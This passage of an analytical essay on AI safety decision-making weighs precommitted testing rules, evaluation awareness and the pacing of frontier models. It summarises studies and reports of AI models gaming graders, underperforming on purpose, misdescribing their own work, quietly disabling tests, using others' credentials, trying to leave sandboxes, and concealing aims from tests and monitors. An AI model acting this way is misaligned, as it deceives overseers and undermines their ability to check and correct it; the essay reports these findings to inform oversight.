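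*Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions* (Gandenberger, 2017) gives the general proof. If the choice to continue depends only on the results so far, then given those results it is equally probable under each hypothesis, so its probability cancels out of Bayes' rule. *Robust Bayesianism and Likelihoodism* (2020) notes that someone who rejects prior probabilities can reach the same conclusion from the likelihood principle, which holds that data count as evidence only through how probable each hypothesis makes them.

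This conclusion has exceptions. *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) points out that a stopping rule can carry information about the unknown quantity. In Gandenberger's example, a regulator suspects that a company chose an unusual trial design because of a bad pilot study it never reported. An AI developer that stops testing early after an internal warning gives outsiders a similar clue.

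If no such exception applies, a Bayesian developer seems to gain nothing from precommitment. Backward induction already gives it the best action for every record of results, and if its aims don't change, it will still want to take that action when the time comes.

Gandenberger agrees with this account of belief but denies that it settles what to do. He imagines two scientists testing the same drug. Mammona wants approval whether or not the drug works, so she keeps testing until the data look good enough or her money runs out. Charis wants approval only if the drug works, and fixes the number of patients beforehand. If their data are identical, a regulator should draw the same conclusion about the drug in both cases. But a regulator that treats both designs alike will encourage every company to copy Mammona.

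He then works out when a regulator should demand stronger evidence from her design. It should do so if

Δ₀ × P × W > Δₐ

Here Δ₀ is the increase in the chance of approving an ineffective drug when the company uses Mammona's design instead of the best fixed one, and Δₐ is the increase in the chance of approving an effective drug. P is the regulator's odds that the drug is ineffective. W is what the regulator gains by rejecting an ineffective drug, divided by what it gains by approving an effective one. For AI models, P is low if most are honest, but W may be very large.

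The regulator must also commit to the stricter standard in advance. Otherwise, if Mammona used her design anyway, the regulator would have identical data and no remaining reason to apply that standard. She could foresee this and ignore the threat. Gandenberger contrasts this with a lone survivor of an apocalypse who finds one of the two reports beside a supply of the drug. He thinks the survivor should ignore the stopping rule because nobody will learn from the survivor's choice.

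Selective reporting is a more direct problem. Suppose a developer can test the same model up to three times, with independent results, and report only a pass. A scheming model then has a 78 percent chance of passing at least once. An outsider who thinks the developer ran a single test will lower the probability of scheming from 10 to 4.7 percent and accept a release of generation 2 with safeguards. The correct probability is 8 percent, which is high enough to call for a pause.

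The timing of tests also matters. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* models a company that wants to keep a drug on the market and can gain by spreading its trials out over time. A precommitted plan can prevent both tactics if it fixes the test dates and requires the developer to publish every reading.

### What a rule is worth if nobody keeps it

A developer's incentives can also change between making the rule and applying it. By the time generation 2 is ready, the developer has paid for its training, customers may be waiting, and a rival may have released something similar. The developer could then ignore the positive result, or revise the estimates behind the rule until the result no longer mattered. For example, to justify releasing generation 2 with safeguards at a 40 percent probability of scheming, it would have to lower its estimate of L from 50 to about 5.

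Let c be the probability that the developer pauses after a positive result, and suppose that it otherwise releases with safeguards. A positive has a probability of 0.15, and releasing after one has an expected payoff of −3.58. The plan for generation 2 is therefore worth

0.167 − 0.15 × 3.58 × (1 − c) = 0.167 − 0.537(1 − c)

The plan is worth 0.113 if c is 90 percent, nothing if c is about 69 percent, and −0.10 if c is 50 percent. Below 69 percent, pausing generation 2 without looking at any evidence would be better. Good's theorem does not guarantee that evidence will help a developer that ignores the warnings it receives.

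The value of c also affects the decision about generation 1. If the developer always keeps its rule, the evidence makes releasing generation 1 with safeguards worthwhile up to an L of 39.9. This limit falls to 34.5 if c is 80 percent and to 26.4 if c is 50 percent. At 50 percent, the limit is below the 31.5 at which the release breaks even by itself, because releasing generation 1 then leads to a worse choice later. The case for releasing a model to learn from it therefore depends partly on how likely developers are to act on what they learn.

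Health economists face a similar choice between paying for more research and paying to get doctors to use existing research. *What methods are currently available for incorporating implementation considerations* describes a method by Fenwick and colleagues that compares four cases, in which information and implementation are each either perfect or at their present level. The table applies this method to generation 2, with the indicator as present information and a c of 50 percent as present implementation.

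| | Pauses after half of positives | Pauses after every positive |
|---|---|---|
| Present indicator | −0.10 | 0.167 |
| Perfect indicator | 0.40 | 0.90 |

A binding rule adds about 0.27 with the present indicator and 0.5 with a perfect one. Better tests make commitment more valuable in this example because, when the indicator is perfect, every ignored warning is about a model that is certainly a schemer.

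### What binding costs

A rule can remain in force after its indicator has stopped being useful. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) re-examined language models that its authors had audited earlier for fairness. Only one of the four models in the first round was still available under the same name in the second. Indicators of scheming can also stop being useful when models are withdrawn or renamed or, less noticeably, when new models learn to recognise the test.

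Suppose the indicator's sensitivity falls from 0.6 to 0.3 before generation 2 is ready. A developer bound to release after a negative result would then have an expected payoff of −0.13, whereas one free to reconsider could pause and get 0. Whether binding is better overall depends on how likely the indicator is to become stale in this way and how reliably an unbound developer would heed valid warnings. If an unbound developer would heed 80 percent of valid warnings, and would always notice a stale indicator and pause, binding is better when the chance of staleness is below about 45 percent. If it would heed 90 percent, the limit falls to about 29 percent.

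Rules written in advance also leave out some kinds of evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the policy of a developer that declined to set thresholds for certain capabilities in advance. The developer reasoned that by the time its models had these capabilities, new evidence might show that the stricter standard was unnecessary, for instance because defenders could use similar capabilities. Pocock likewise did not expect doctors to accept a significance test as the only reason to stop a trial, since they would also consider their own experience and results from elsewhere. A developer that followed its indicator mechanically would have to ignore an employee who brought proof of scheming after a negative reading.

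A developer that knows the threshold also knows exactly how much it has to achieve. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, model a company that pays for research on a product and a regulator that approves or rejects it. If the company alone decides when to apply, it stops its research as soon as the regulator is just willing to approve. For generation 2, that point is a 6.5 percent probability of scheming. A release with safeguards is then worth nothing to society on average, so the developer would keep all the benefit of the evidence.

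Giving the regulator more power doesn't fully solve the problem. If the regulator can keep asking for more research without committing to a standard, it asks for too much, because the company pays for it. As a result, the company gives up on products that might have been good. Henry and Ottaviani find that the regulator should commit to a more lenient standard than it would otherwise demand. The company then does more research, and both are better off. But when research is expensive enough, society may do best by letting the company decide when to apply.

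### Rules that change in a stated way

The best commitment is sometimes a threshold that changes as the evidence comes in. *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* (McClellan, 2022) studies a regulator that can commit to any approval rule, which the company doing the research knows from the start. The best rule starts with a fixed threshold for approval. If the evidence becomes so discouraging that the company is about to abandon its research, the regulator lowers the threshold just enough to keep it going, and doesn't raise it again if the evidence improves. Once the evidence falls below a final limit, the regulator lets the company quit.

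If the company has private information, the regulator may also offer a fast track. An optimistic company gets a low threshold at first but faces a higher one if early results disappoint. This discourages companies from exaggerating their confidence, because a company with a weak product is more likely to face the higher threshold.

McClellan's lower threshold would be hard to defend for scheming. It keeps research going after bad news, but longer periods of research then lead to more mistaken approvals. A mistakenly approved drug can harm many people, but regulators can usually withdraw it. The fast track applies better to AI, since a developer confident in its methods could accept tighter limits after a bad result in return for an earlier release.

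Clinical trials combine prespecified boundaries with judgement. Ciolino and colleagues recommend that investigators set the boundaries in advance and that an independent monitoring board treat them as guidance. A trial of insulin treatment after strokes, for example, had boundaries for stopping if success became unlikely, but other evidence could override them. *Type I error control and interim monitoring for co-primary hypotheses* describes a Covid treatment trial whose boundaries change as data accumulate, using a formula written beforehand. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit also changes with the evidence, and their theorem shows that a regulator has no reason to abandon it later.

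In medicine, the use of non-binding boundaries depends on the board's independence. A developer that overrules its own threshold has money at stake, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that AI companies revise their voluntary commitments unilaterally. In February 2026, for instance, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause. When one company weakens its standards, others have a commercial reason to follow. A commitment that the company can change at any time therefore hardly raises c.

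A workable plan for a series of models would therefore need to state more than a threshold:

- the indicator, its estimated error rates, and how closely results from successive models are likely to agree
- the date of each test, with a duty to publish every reading, including repeats
- the boundaries for each generation, which widen as the possible loss grows
- the action at each boundary, and the safeguards in force while the evidence is still inconclusive
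- the date or event after which the indicator no longer counts, and a default action if nothing has replaced it
- who outside the developer can approve a change

The plan could also let stricter rules take effect at once but apply looser ones only to results that nobody has yet seen. The developer could then replace an outdated indicator but could not use the change to dismiss a positive reading it already had. The delay in applying a looser rule would matter most when a faulty test had produced the positive reading. Even then, the developer in the example would lose little, because discarding the reading would return the probability of scheming to 10 percent, and at that probability it should pause generation 2 anyway until it has a valid result.

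## How much the next model's tests can reveal

Such a plan needs estimates of how often its indicator is wrong and how far a result from one model applies to the next. The case for building the next model and the case for holding back both depend on these estimates.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, threatens both. A schemer that recognises a test can pass it on purpose, which lowers the test's sensitivity. Several groups measured evaluation awareness in 2026, and their results seem at first to conflict.

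### Six models in tests and in real use

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models behaved in a safety test and in real work. It covers long tasks in which an AI agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. The news site Infobae reports that the test measured whether agents respect warnings, and that the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

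In this study, all six models behaved worse when tested. Their success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test than in comparable real work, according to Infobae. The usual fear is the opposite, that models behave better when they know someone is testing them. The models also stated in their reasoning that they were in a test in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test runs and 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real cases. The mistakes in real cases matter because a schemer that held back whenever it suspected a test would also hold back in some of its real work. Records of ordinary use would then understate what it would do once it was sure it was not being tested.

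Awareness of being evaluated doesn't explain the gap on its own. When Hsu and Arnesen told the agent only that it was in an evaluation, its performance did not change significantly. When they also told it what the evaluation measured, performance changed substantially, and a correct description had the opposite effect to an incorrect one. The models with the widest gaps also stated a wrong objective most often.

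The figures in Infobae show how much a model's guess about what a test measures matters. Runs in which the model guessed correctly succeeded 61.3 percent of the time, compared with 46.1 percent overall. Runs in which the model thought the test measured resistance to prompt injection (malicious instructions planted in the material an agent reads) succeeded only 22.8 percent of the time, understandably, since an agent that mistakes a warning for a planted instruction has good reason to ignore it.

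*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar split in a smaller setting, using one open model, Qwen3-32B, and a set of requests that test a model's limits. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than as a test of its boundaries. In both studies, a single measure of awareness would have hidden the difference.

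Hsu and Arnesen's study covers only six models, and its test cases only approximately match real ones. Ignoring a warning is also very different from scheming, because an agent can do it openly and by mistake. The study is still useful for estimating false alarms. In this case, a developer that treated a failed test as a sign of bad intent would often have penalised a model for misunderstanding the question.

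Training can produce false alarms as well. In an August 2026 study by Qi and colleagues, summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks it could find, many of which rewarded cheating. This model often cheated on graded tasks. On alignment tasks that involved no hacking, benchmark or grading, it was no worse than the ordinary model and refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. It did these things only when a prompt said that it would be graded and the grader was clearly visible. A test with an obvious grader would therefore make this model look much worse than ordinary use would. Whether that is a false alarm depends on how often the model's later work looks like a graded task.

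### A line about testing

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an informal experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 behaved better when told it was being tested, which is the effect people usually fear. peralice gave the model a honeypot, a task that offers an obvious but improper shortcut, and it took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs. The rate fell to 7 percent when peralice added one line to the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for the model's predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent.

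This seems to contradict Hsu and Arnesen's finding that a bare statement about evaluation has no significant effect. But the added line also gives the model a fair idea of what the benchmark measures, and the experiment can't show whether the line worked because it revealed that objective or because it mentioned evaluation.

peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days, and later dropped an earlier title that described the model as paranoid. The result concerns one added line in one environment, and the behaviour is cheating, which need not involve any hidden long-term aim. The rest of the post is a better guide to what a low rate means. Across a wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs, and the next most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5, in about 30 percent. peralice thought at first that Anthropic might have solved the problem, and that the few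 runs marked as cheating were errors by the grader. On a closer look, the model had misdescribed its own solutions, claiming to use slightly different numbers from the ones in its code. It also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws. peralice concluded that it lied, overclaimed and exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5.

Apollo Research had found an effect in the same direction a year earlier. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) said that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased its covert harmful behaviour, while adding awareness reduced it. One explanation that fits all these results is that a model that recognises a test tends to do what it thinks the test rewards. Models could easily guess that they should behave well in Apollo's tests and in the honeypot, but many guessed wrong in OpenAI's test and did worse.

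If this is right, the tests' errors will change direction as models improve. A more capable model should guess the objective correctly more often, so honest models will fail by mistake less often and schemers will know better what to conceal. Tests that now raise too many false alarms may start to miss more schemers. This inference rests on a handful of studies, but it is a reason not to be reassured by the direction of OpenAI's gap.

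### Awareness from one generation to the next

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three sources of evidence: fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that search for failures. Fixed tests are good for comparing models and noticing when a new one is worse. But Infobae reports OpenAI's view that each new generation of models is better at detecting these tests. Stronger models more easily notice inconsistent replies from simulated tools, artificial data, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a response. An environment that looked realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next, so a developer can't measure a test's sensitivity once and use the figure for the whole series.

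Some of this awareness appears without anyone training for it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) followed an early version of OpenAI's o3 model through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards for good answers. The training aimed only at capability, yet the share of alignment tests in which the model said someone was testing its alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero. Hobbhahn's talk also gives 20.6 percent, compared with 1 to 2 percent for Anthropic's older Claude Sonnet 3.7. The 20.6 percent appears to come from the same measurement, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence.

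The same researchers also studied a wider habit they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or overseen, whether or not it believes it is being tested. Metagaming did not consistently lead to good or bad conduct. In one test, the model fills in a survey about the powers it wants and then must give a copy to a safety board. Over training, the model reasoned more and more about oversight, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began.

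Later training to make the model behave had mixed effects. The next table shows the rates that Schoen and Nitishinskaya report for two tests, one where the model has a reason to falsify a log and one where it has a reason to answer badly on purpose.

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
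| Answering badly on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

The researchers say they can't yet tell whether the apparent success in the first row came from the model learning to behave well for good reasons or learning to stop putting its metagaming into words. An earlier OpenAI project raised the same doubt. A training method meant to reduce scheming cut the rate of covert actions from 13 to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in the smaller o4-mini, but OpenAI warned that better recognition of tests might account for part of the fall. Paul Christiano, who formerly led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, lectured on the general problem in 2026. According to *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), models that developers penalise for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

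Awareness that a model doesn't express is harder to count. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open models and found almost no stated awareness in most of them. It warns that a monitor that reads only a model's output will miss awareness the model acts on without stating it. Anthropic therefore also examines its models' internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how the company did this for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading those states reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice.

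| Model | Transcripts with a score of 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The last step is the largest, and it fits peralice's finding, since Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. But cheema objects that Anthropic does little to estimate how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Awareness could make a model's choice more honest, less honest or just more cautious. Without that estimate, an outsider who learns that awareness rose from 36 to 43 percent can't tell how much less to trust a good result.

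Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that its measures of this awareness are imperfect, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company adds that a model could deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, for instance to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces.

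### From rates to likelihood ratios

None of these studies measures the sensitivity or the false-alarm rate of a test for scheming, because nobody has a set of models that they know to be schemers and another that they know to be honest. The studies do suggest how far the two rates could move. In the running example, the developer puts the probability of scheming at 10 percent, and an indicator with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 is worth 0.167. More generally, as long as a negative result leads to a release with safeguards, its value to this developer is

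0.63 × (1 − false-alarm rate) − (1 − sensitivity)

or zero if that is negative. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1, the value is positive only above the sensitivity of about 0.43 found earlier.

The next table shows four changes to the indicator. The last two columns give its value to the developer at 10 percent and to a more optimistic developer at 5 percent. Without evidence, the first would pause generation 2 and the second would release it with safeguards.

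| Indicator | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Scheming after a positive, from 10% | Scheming after a negative, from 10% | Value at 10% | Value at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.10 | 40% | 4.7% | 0.167 | 0.23 |
| All models fail more often by mistake | 0.77 | 0.47 | 15% | 4.7% | 0.098 | 0.07 |
| Schemers pass slightly more often | 0.56 | 0.10 | 38% | 5.2% | 0.125 | 0.21 |
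| Schemers pass much more often | 0.12 | 0.10 | 12% | 9.8% | 0 | 0 |
| All models pass much more often | 0.12 | 0.02 | 40% | 9.0% | 0 | 0.05 |

The second row adds 37.4 percentage points, the widest gap in OpenAI's study, to the false-alarm rate. It assumes that a schemer is as likely as an honest model to misread the test and fail for that reason. The likelihood ratio of a positive result then falls from 6 to 1.6. The ratio of a negative result stays at 0.44, because confusion removes the same proportion of passes from both groups. Failing a test that many models fail by accident is therefore weak evidence of scheming, but a pass, though less common, is as informative as before.

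Concealment has the opposite effect. When peralice added the line, Fable 5.1's cheating fell from 57 to 53 percent. The third row reduces the sensitivity by the same proportion, and the indicator keeps most of its value. The fourth row instead uses Fable 5.2's fall from 34 to 7 percent. Both likelihood ratios are then close to 1, and neither developer has a reason to run the test.

In the last row, honest models also recognise the test, and their failure rate falls in the same proportion as that of scheming models. Only 3 percent of models then test positive, instead of 15 percent, but a positive result still raises the probability of scheming to 40 percent. A negative result hardly changes it. The optimistic developer still gains something from the test, because it would stop a release after a positive result. The test no longer helps the pessimistic developer, who needs more reassurance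 than a negative result can now provide.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tested three Anthropic models, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5, and found no case in which they sabotaged research. It called this encouraging initial evidence, but warned that a sophisticated model might sabotage research only when confident of success, and that its methods might not catch such a model. UK AISI would not have needed this caveat if it had found a single clear case of sabotage.

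The advantage of positive results depends on a low false-alarm rate. Suppose one in 1,000 honest models and one in 20 schemers would ever write out a plan to deceive their overseers in a test. A single run with such a plan then raises the probability of scheming from 10 to 85 percent. If honest models often write such plans because they think they are being asked for a story about a deceptive machine, the run is very weak evidence of scheming. OpenAI's gap is a warning that honest models can fail more often than testers expect.

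Repeated runs can recover some of the lost sensitivity. A model that cheats in 7 percent of runs has a 97 percent chance of cheating at least once in 50 runs, and peralice's lower rate was still easy to see. More runs don't help with a model that recognises the test every time. They also produce more accidental failures by honest models, so the tester has to know how often those occur before drawing a conclusion from a rate of 7 percent.

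The internal scores that Anthropic reports give another rough check. Suppose that a schemer would pass every test that it recognised and acted on, and that the original sensitivity of 0.6 didn't include this effect. The indicator would then be worth nothing to the pessimistic developer if the schemer recognised and acted on more than 28 percent of the tests it would otherwise have failed. All four models in the system card score above that figure. This comparison is close to the worst case, since much of the awareness may have had harmless effects, but the system card doesn't contain the figures needed to rule that case out.

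### Whether a good record carries over

An earlier variant of the running example allowed for some chance that the two generations were unrelated. A change in one direction may be more realistic: a training method that produced honest models starts to produce schemers once the models are capable enough. Let d be the probability that this happens between generation 1 and generation 2. After a negative result on generation 1, the probability that generation 2 schemes is

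0.047 + 0.953 × d

This has to stay below 6.5 percent to justify a release with safeguards, so d has to stay below about 1.9 percent. If d is 1 percent, the value of the observation falls from 0.167 to 0.080. If d were above 6.5 percent, even a perfect indicator that proved generation 1 was honest would have no value for this decision.

Nobody has a record long enough to support such a low figure. A researcher relying only on past experience would need about 154 successive generations without a change to conclude with 95 percent confidence that the chance of one is below 1.9 percent. The researcher would also have to know that each of those models was honest. A developer can claim a low d only if it has some other reason, such as understanding why its training method produces honest models and why more capability won't change that.

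The evidence so far suggests that relevant behaviour can change from one model to the next. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 responded very differently to the same line about testing. The steps between models may also be getting larger. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's statement that a change of slope now describes its capability trend better than a one-time jump. The research organisation METR judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released, so even evidence about a given model may come from a slightly different version of it.

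Anthropic's safety argument for Mythos 5.2 lists what has changed since earlier models. On thezvi's reading, the company says that the model is better at acting covertly, but not by enough to invalidate the argument. It grants that two other claims are weaker, says their conclusions had more support than they needed, and treats the remaining five as unchanged. thezvi likes this format and sees little alternative when releases are so frequent, but he fears it will let arguments stay in use after they stop being credible, because each change seems too small to matter.

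The running example shows how this could happen. A 1 percent chance of a change is below the limit of 1.9 percent, so the developer can release generation 2 based on the old negative result. If there is another 1 percent chance of a change before generation 3 and the stakes are the same, the probability of scheming reaches 6.6 percent, and the old result no longer justifies a release. Each step looks small, so a developer that considered only the latest one would miss the point at which it needed new evidence.

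OpenAI seems to accept the general point. According to a Japanese-language report on the news aggregator HeadTopics, the company has warned that the reasons for trusting one generation of models may not be enough to trust a more capable one.

The obvious remedy is to test generation 2 itself before release. If both generations test negative and the second test is as accurate as the first, the limit on d rises from 1.9 to about 9.3 percent. This is a strong argument for building the next model and studying it before deciding. But the gain depends on the second test working as well as the first, and the same increase in capability that makes new evidence necessary can also weaken the test. If its sensitivity has fallen to 0.12, as in the fourth row of the table, the limit is only 2.1 percent.

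Those who would hold back have the reverse problem. Their tests may stay sensitive, but the results have to apply to later models. Schoen and Nitishinskaya's work is a modest example of a finding that might apply, since it traced awareness to a type of training that developers will use again.

### Evidence that does not need a convincing test

Supporters of building and learning reply that staged tests were not meant to be the only evidence. Business Standard reports that Anthropic plans to keep arguments that don't depend on realistic tests, such as those based on monitoring models in use. Limited internal use of OpenAI's long-running model also revealed faults that its tests had missed.

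*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, examined about 8,600 real-world sessions with coding agents for two kinds of misconduct: evading monitoring, for example by disabling a test without permission, and overselling, which includes calling unfinished work complete. An AI judge scored each session against detailed written criteria. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences.

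| Sessions | Severe evasion of monitoring | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| Public collection of coding sessions | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own use | 0.0% | 0.1% |

In some of the severe cases, the agent reasoned that it shouldn't disable tests, then quietly disabled them. This is closer to covert misconduct than most results from staged tests, and nobody set up the situation to elicit it. It still falls short of scheming, because an agent can hide a failed test just to finish a task, with no further aim.

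The difference between the two rows is larger than the effects in many model comparisons. Different people used different agents for different work, and Zhang warns that even the rates for individual models in the study aren't comparable, because each model ran on a non-random share of the sessions. To learn whether generation 2 was worse than generation 1, a developer would have to give both the same kind of work. Deployment Simulation, a method that OpenAI uses during development, comes close by replaying anonymised real conversations with different models. OpenAI has used it to find blind spots in its usual tests. Like other tests, it can fail, because a capable model may detect the simulation from inconsistencies in the simulated tool replies.

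Counts of incidents are weaker evidence than rates. A collection of public reports, such as the one Shaffer Shane and colleagues gathered on X, grows when more people use agents, when agents take on longer tasks, and when users become more interested in posting about misconduct. It could grow quickly even while every model became safer. The existence of an incident is also weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, because almost any widely used model would have some. At a rate of 1.9 percent per session, an agent has a 99 percent chance of at least one severe case within 240 sessions.

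Real use has the advantage of scale. Suppose that a schemer acts on its aims once in 10,000 sessions and that monitors catch half of these acts. A review of 8,600 sessions then has a 35 percent chance of catching at least one. Even with no false alarms, that chance would have to be at least 37 percent for a clean record to be worth anything to the pessimistic developer. Reviewing 86,000 sessions raises the chance to 99 percent. Monitoring could therefore provide the reassurance that a staged test no longer can, provided that the schemer acts at random moments. If it instead waits for a single important opportunity, its record will stay clean until then, however many sessions are reviewed.

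Monitoring also relies on features of the models that may not last. Monitors commonly read an agent's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. Drawing on tests of unreleased models, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected. So far, metagaming seems rare in ordinary use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.01 percent of a sample of internal Codex conversations and about 0.03 percent of ChatGPT's turns in another sample, but these figures cover only what the models put into words.

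Audits, by contrast, are deliberate searches for failures. Infobae reports that OpenAI gives auditing agents a large amount of computing power for this. These agents have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing checks that stood in their way, trying to leave a closed environment to recover lost data, and making up records without telling the user. According to HeadTopics, such an audit can't establish how often this behaviour occurs in real use.

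An audit that often raises false alarms can still be useful to a developer that needs reassurance. Suppose an audit would expose 90 percent of schemers but would also find something alarming in half of all honest models. A positive result would raise the probability of scheming only from 10 to 17 percent, but a negative result would lower it to 2.2 percent. The audit is worth 0.215 in the running example, more than the original indicator. The developer would hold back many honest models, but the models it released would be much less likely to be schemers. To claim a sensitivity of 90 percent, the auditors would have to show that they can expose a model that is trying to hide its aims. They could practise on models deliberately trained to conceal an aim, although a real schemer might conceal its aims differently.

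Tests of the abilities that scheming requires also depend less on a model's inclinations, since a model that can't scheme has nothing to hide. The example given earlier, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.8, is worth 0.076 to the developer at 10 percent. Once more than about 92 percent of honest models have the ability being tested, too few of them pass for the test to be worth running. Recognising a test is one of these abilities, and the models in OpenAI's study already claimed to do it in most test runs. Schemers that deliberately underperform would also lower the test's sensitivity. At a false-alarm rate of 0.8, the test is worthless if more than about 13 percent of schemers can hide the ability.

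## What one more generation costs and what a pause buys

Whether a test is worth having depends on both how good it is and how much harm comes from the generation that provides it. The two-generation example combined all the harm from a release into one loss, L, and counted only the benefits of the withheld model as the loss from a pause. In practice, both losses have several parts, and most of them depend on how fast new models arrive.

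### How long a generation lasts

According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days later. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to slowing AI, counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. Several releases can belong to the same generation, since models can share most of their training. New base models, which start with a long stage of training called pretraining, come out less often.

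Studying a model properly may take longer than these gaps allow. Freedom Bunker reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model for research on later ones, so people can study it first. Anthropic now waits 14 days. These figures are judgements about how much time people need, not records of how long evaluations have taken. But if 60 days is about right, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 before anyone could have finished a serious study of Opus 5.5.

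How much capability each model adds is harder to measure than how often a new one appears. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests tracking it with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for general capability, but warns that companies might game any one measure, for example by making a model underperform on purpose. Computing power is easier to count, though it measures what goes into a model and not what the model can do. Gan cites a 2022 finding that the computing power used to train models had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s.

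Forecasts of future growth vary widely. One important period is the time between an AI that fully automates coding and one that outperforms top experts at almost all mental work. The project's median forecasts for this period range from 9 to 18 months, but there is a 10% chance that it lasts at least 3.6 years in one forecast and at least 15.5 years in another.

### The cost of going on

The first two parts of the cost correspond to Gan's two kinds of hazard. State hazard comes from using the present model, and step hazard comes from moving to a stronger one. Both rise steeply with capability in his main scenario, which covers the stretch just described and lasts 18 months at full speed. Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, so one more generation adds little danger early on and a great deal later.

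The third part is evidence that arrives too late to use. thezvi notes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI trained models for months while the models could use what amounted to a shared message board, and that the company noticed only after its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In the two-generation example, evidence from generation 1 justifies releasing that model with safeguards as long as L is no higher than 39.9. That limit falls to 35.7 if there is an even chance that the evidence arrives after the choice about generation 2.

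Developers also make commitments that become harder to break. *We Should Slow Down* (2026) raises the concern that the two leading companies have to repay debts and justify their valuations. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* also describes a tension between calls for restraint and the money companies are raising. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that safety measures could reduce revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. If such pressures made a developer 80 rather than 90 percent likely to pause after a positive result, the value of the plan for generation 2 in the example would fall by about half, from 0.113 to 0.060.

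### The cost of stopping

A pause delays the benefits of better models. Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but he takes this delay seriously. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

A pause also gives rivals time to catch up. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if US companies halted, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. A company that paused alone would have less time, since Freedom Bunker reports Amodei as saying that the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

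Models already in use remain dangerous during a pause. In Gan's scenario this hardly matters at the start, when the state hazard is about 0.002 a month. By the end of a full-speed run the hazard is about 0.6 a month, so keeping the newest model in use for another month would bring about a 45 percent chance of catastrophe. A developer that waited this long would have to withdraw that model as well as stop building new ones, and would lose the model's benefits.

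### Four ways to slow down

The AI Futures Project published its proposals after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. It lists four options, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to carry out.

| Option | Example | A weakness the project names |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves outside customers | Companies could prepare training data for later |
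| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for outside customers, 25% for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes early, when it is worth least |
| Older models for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
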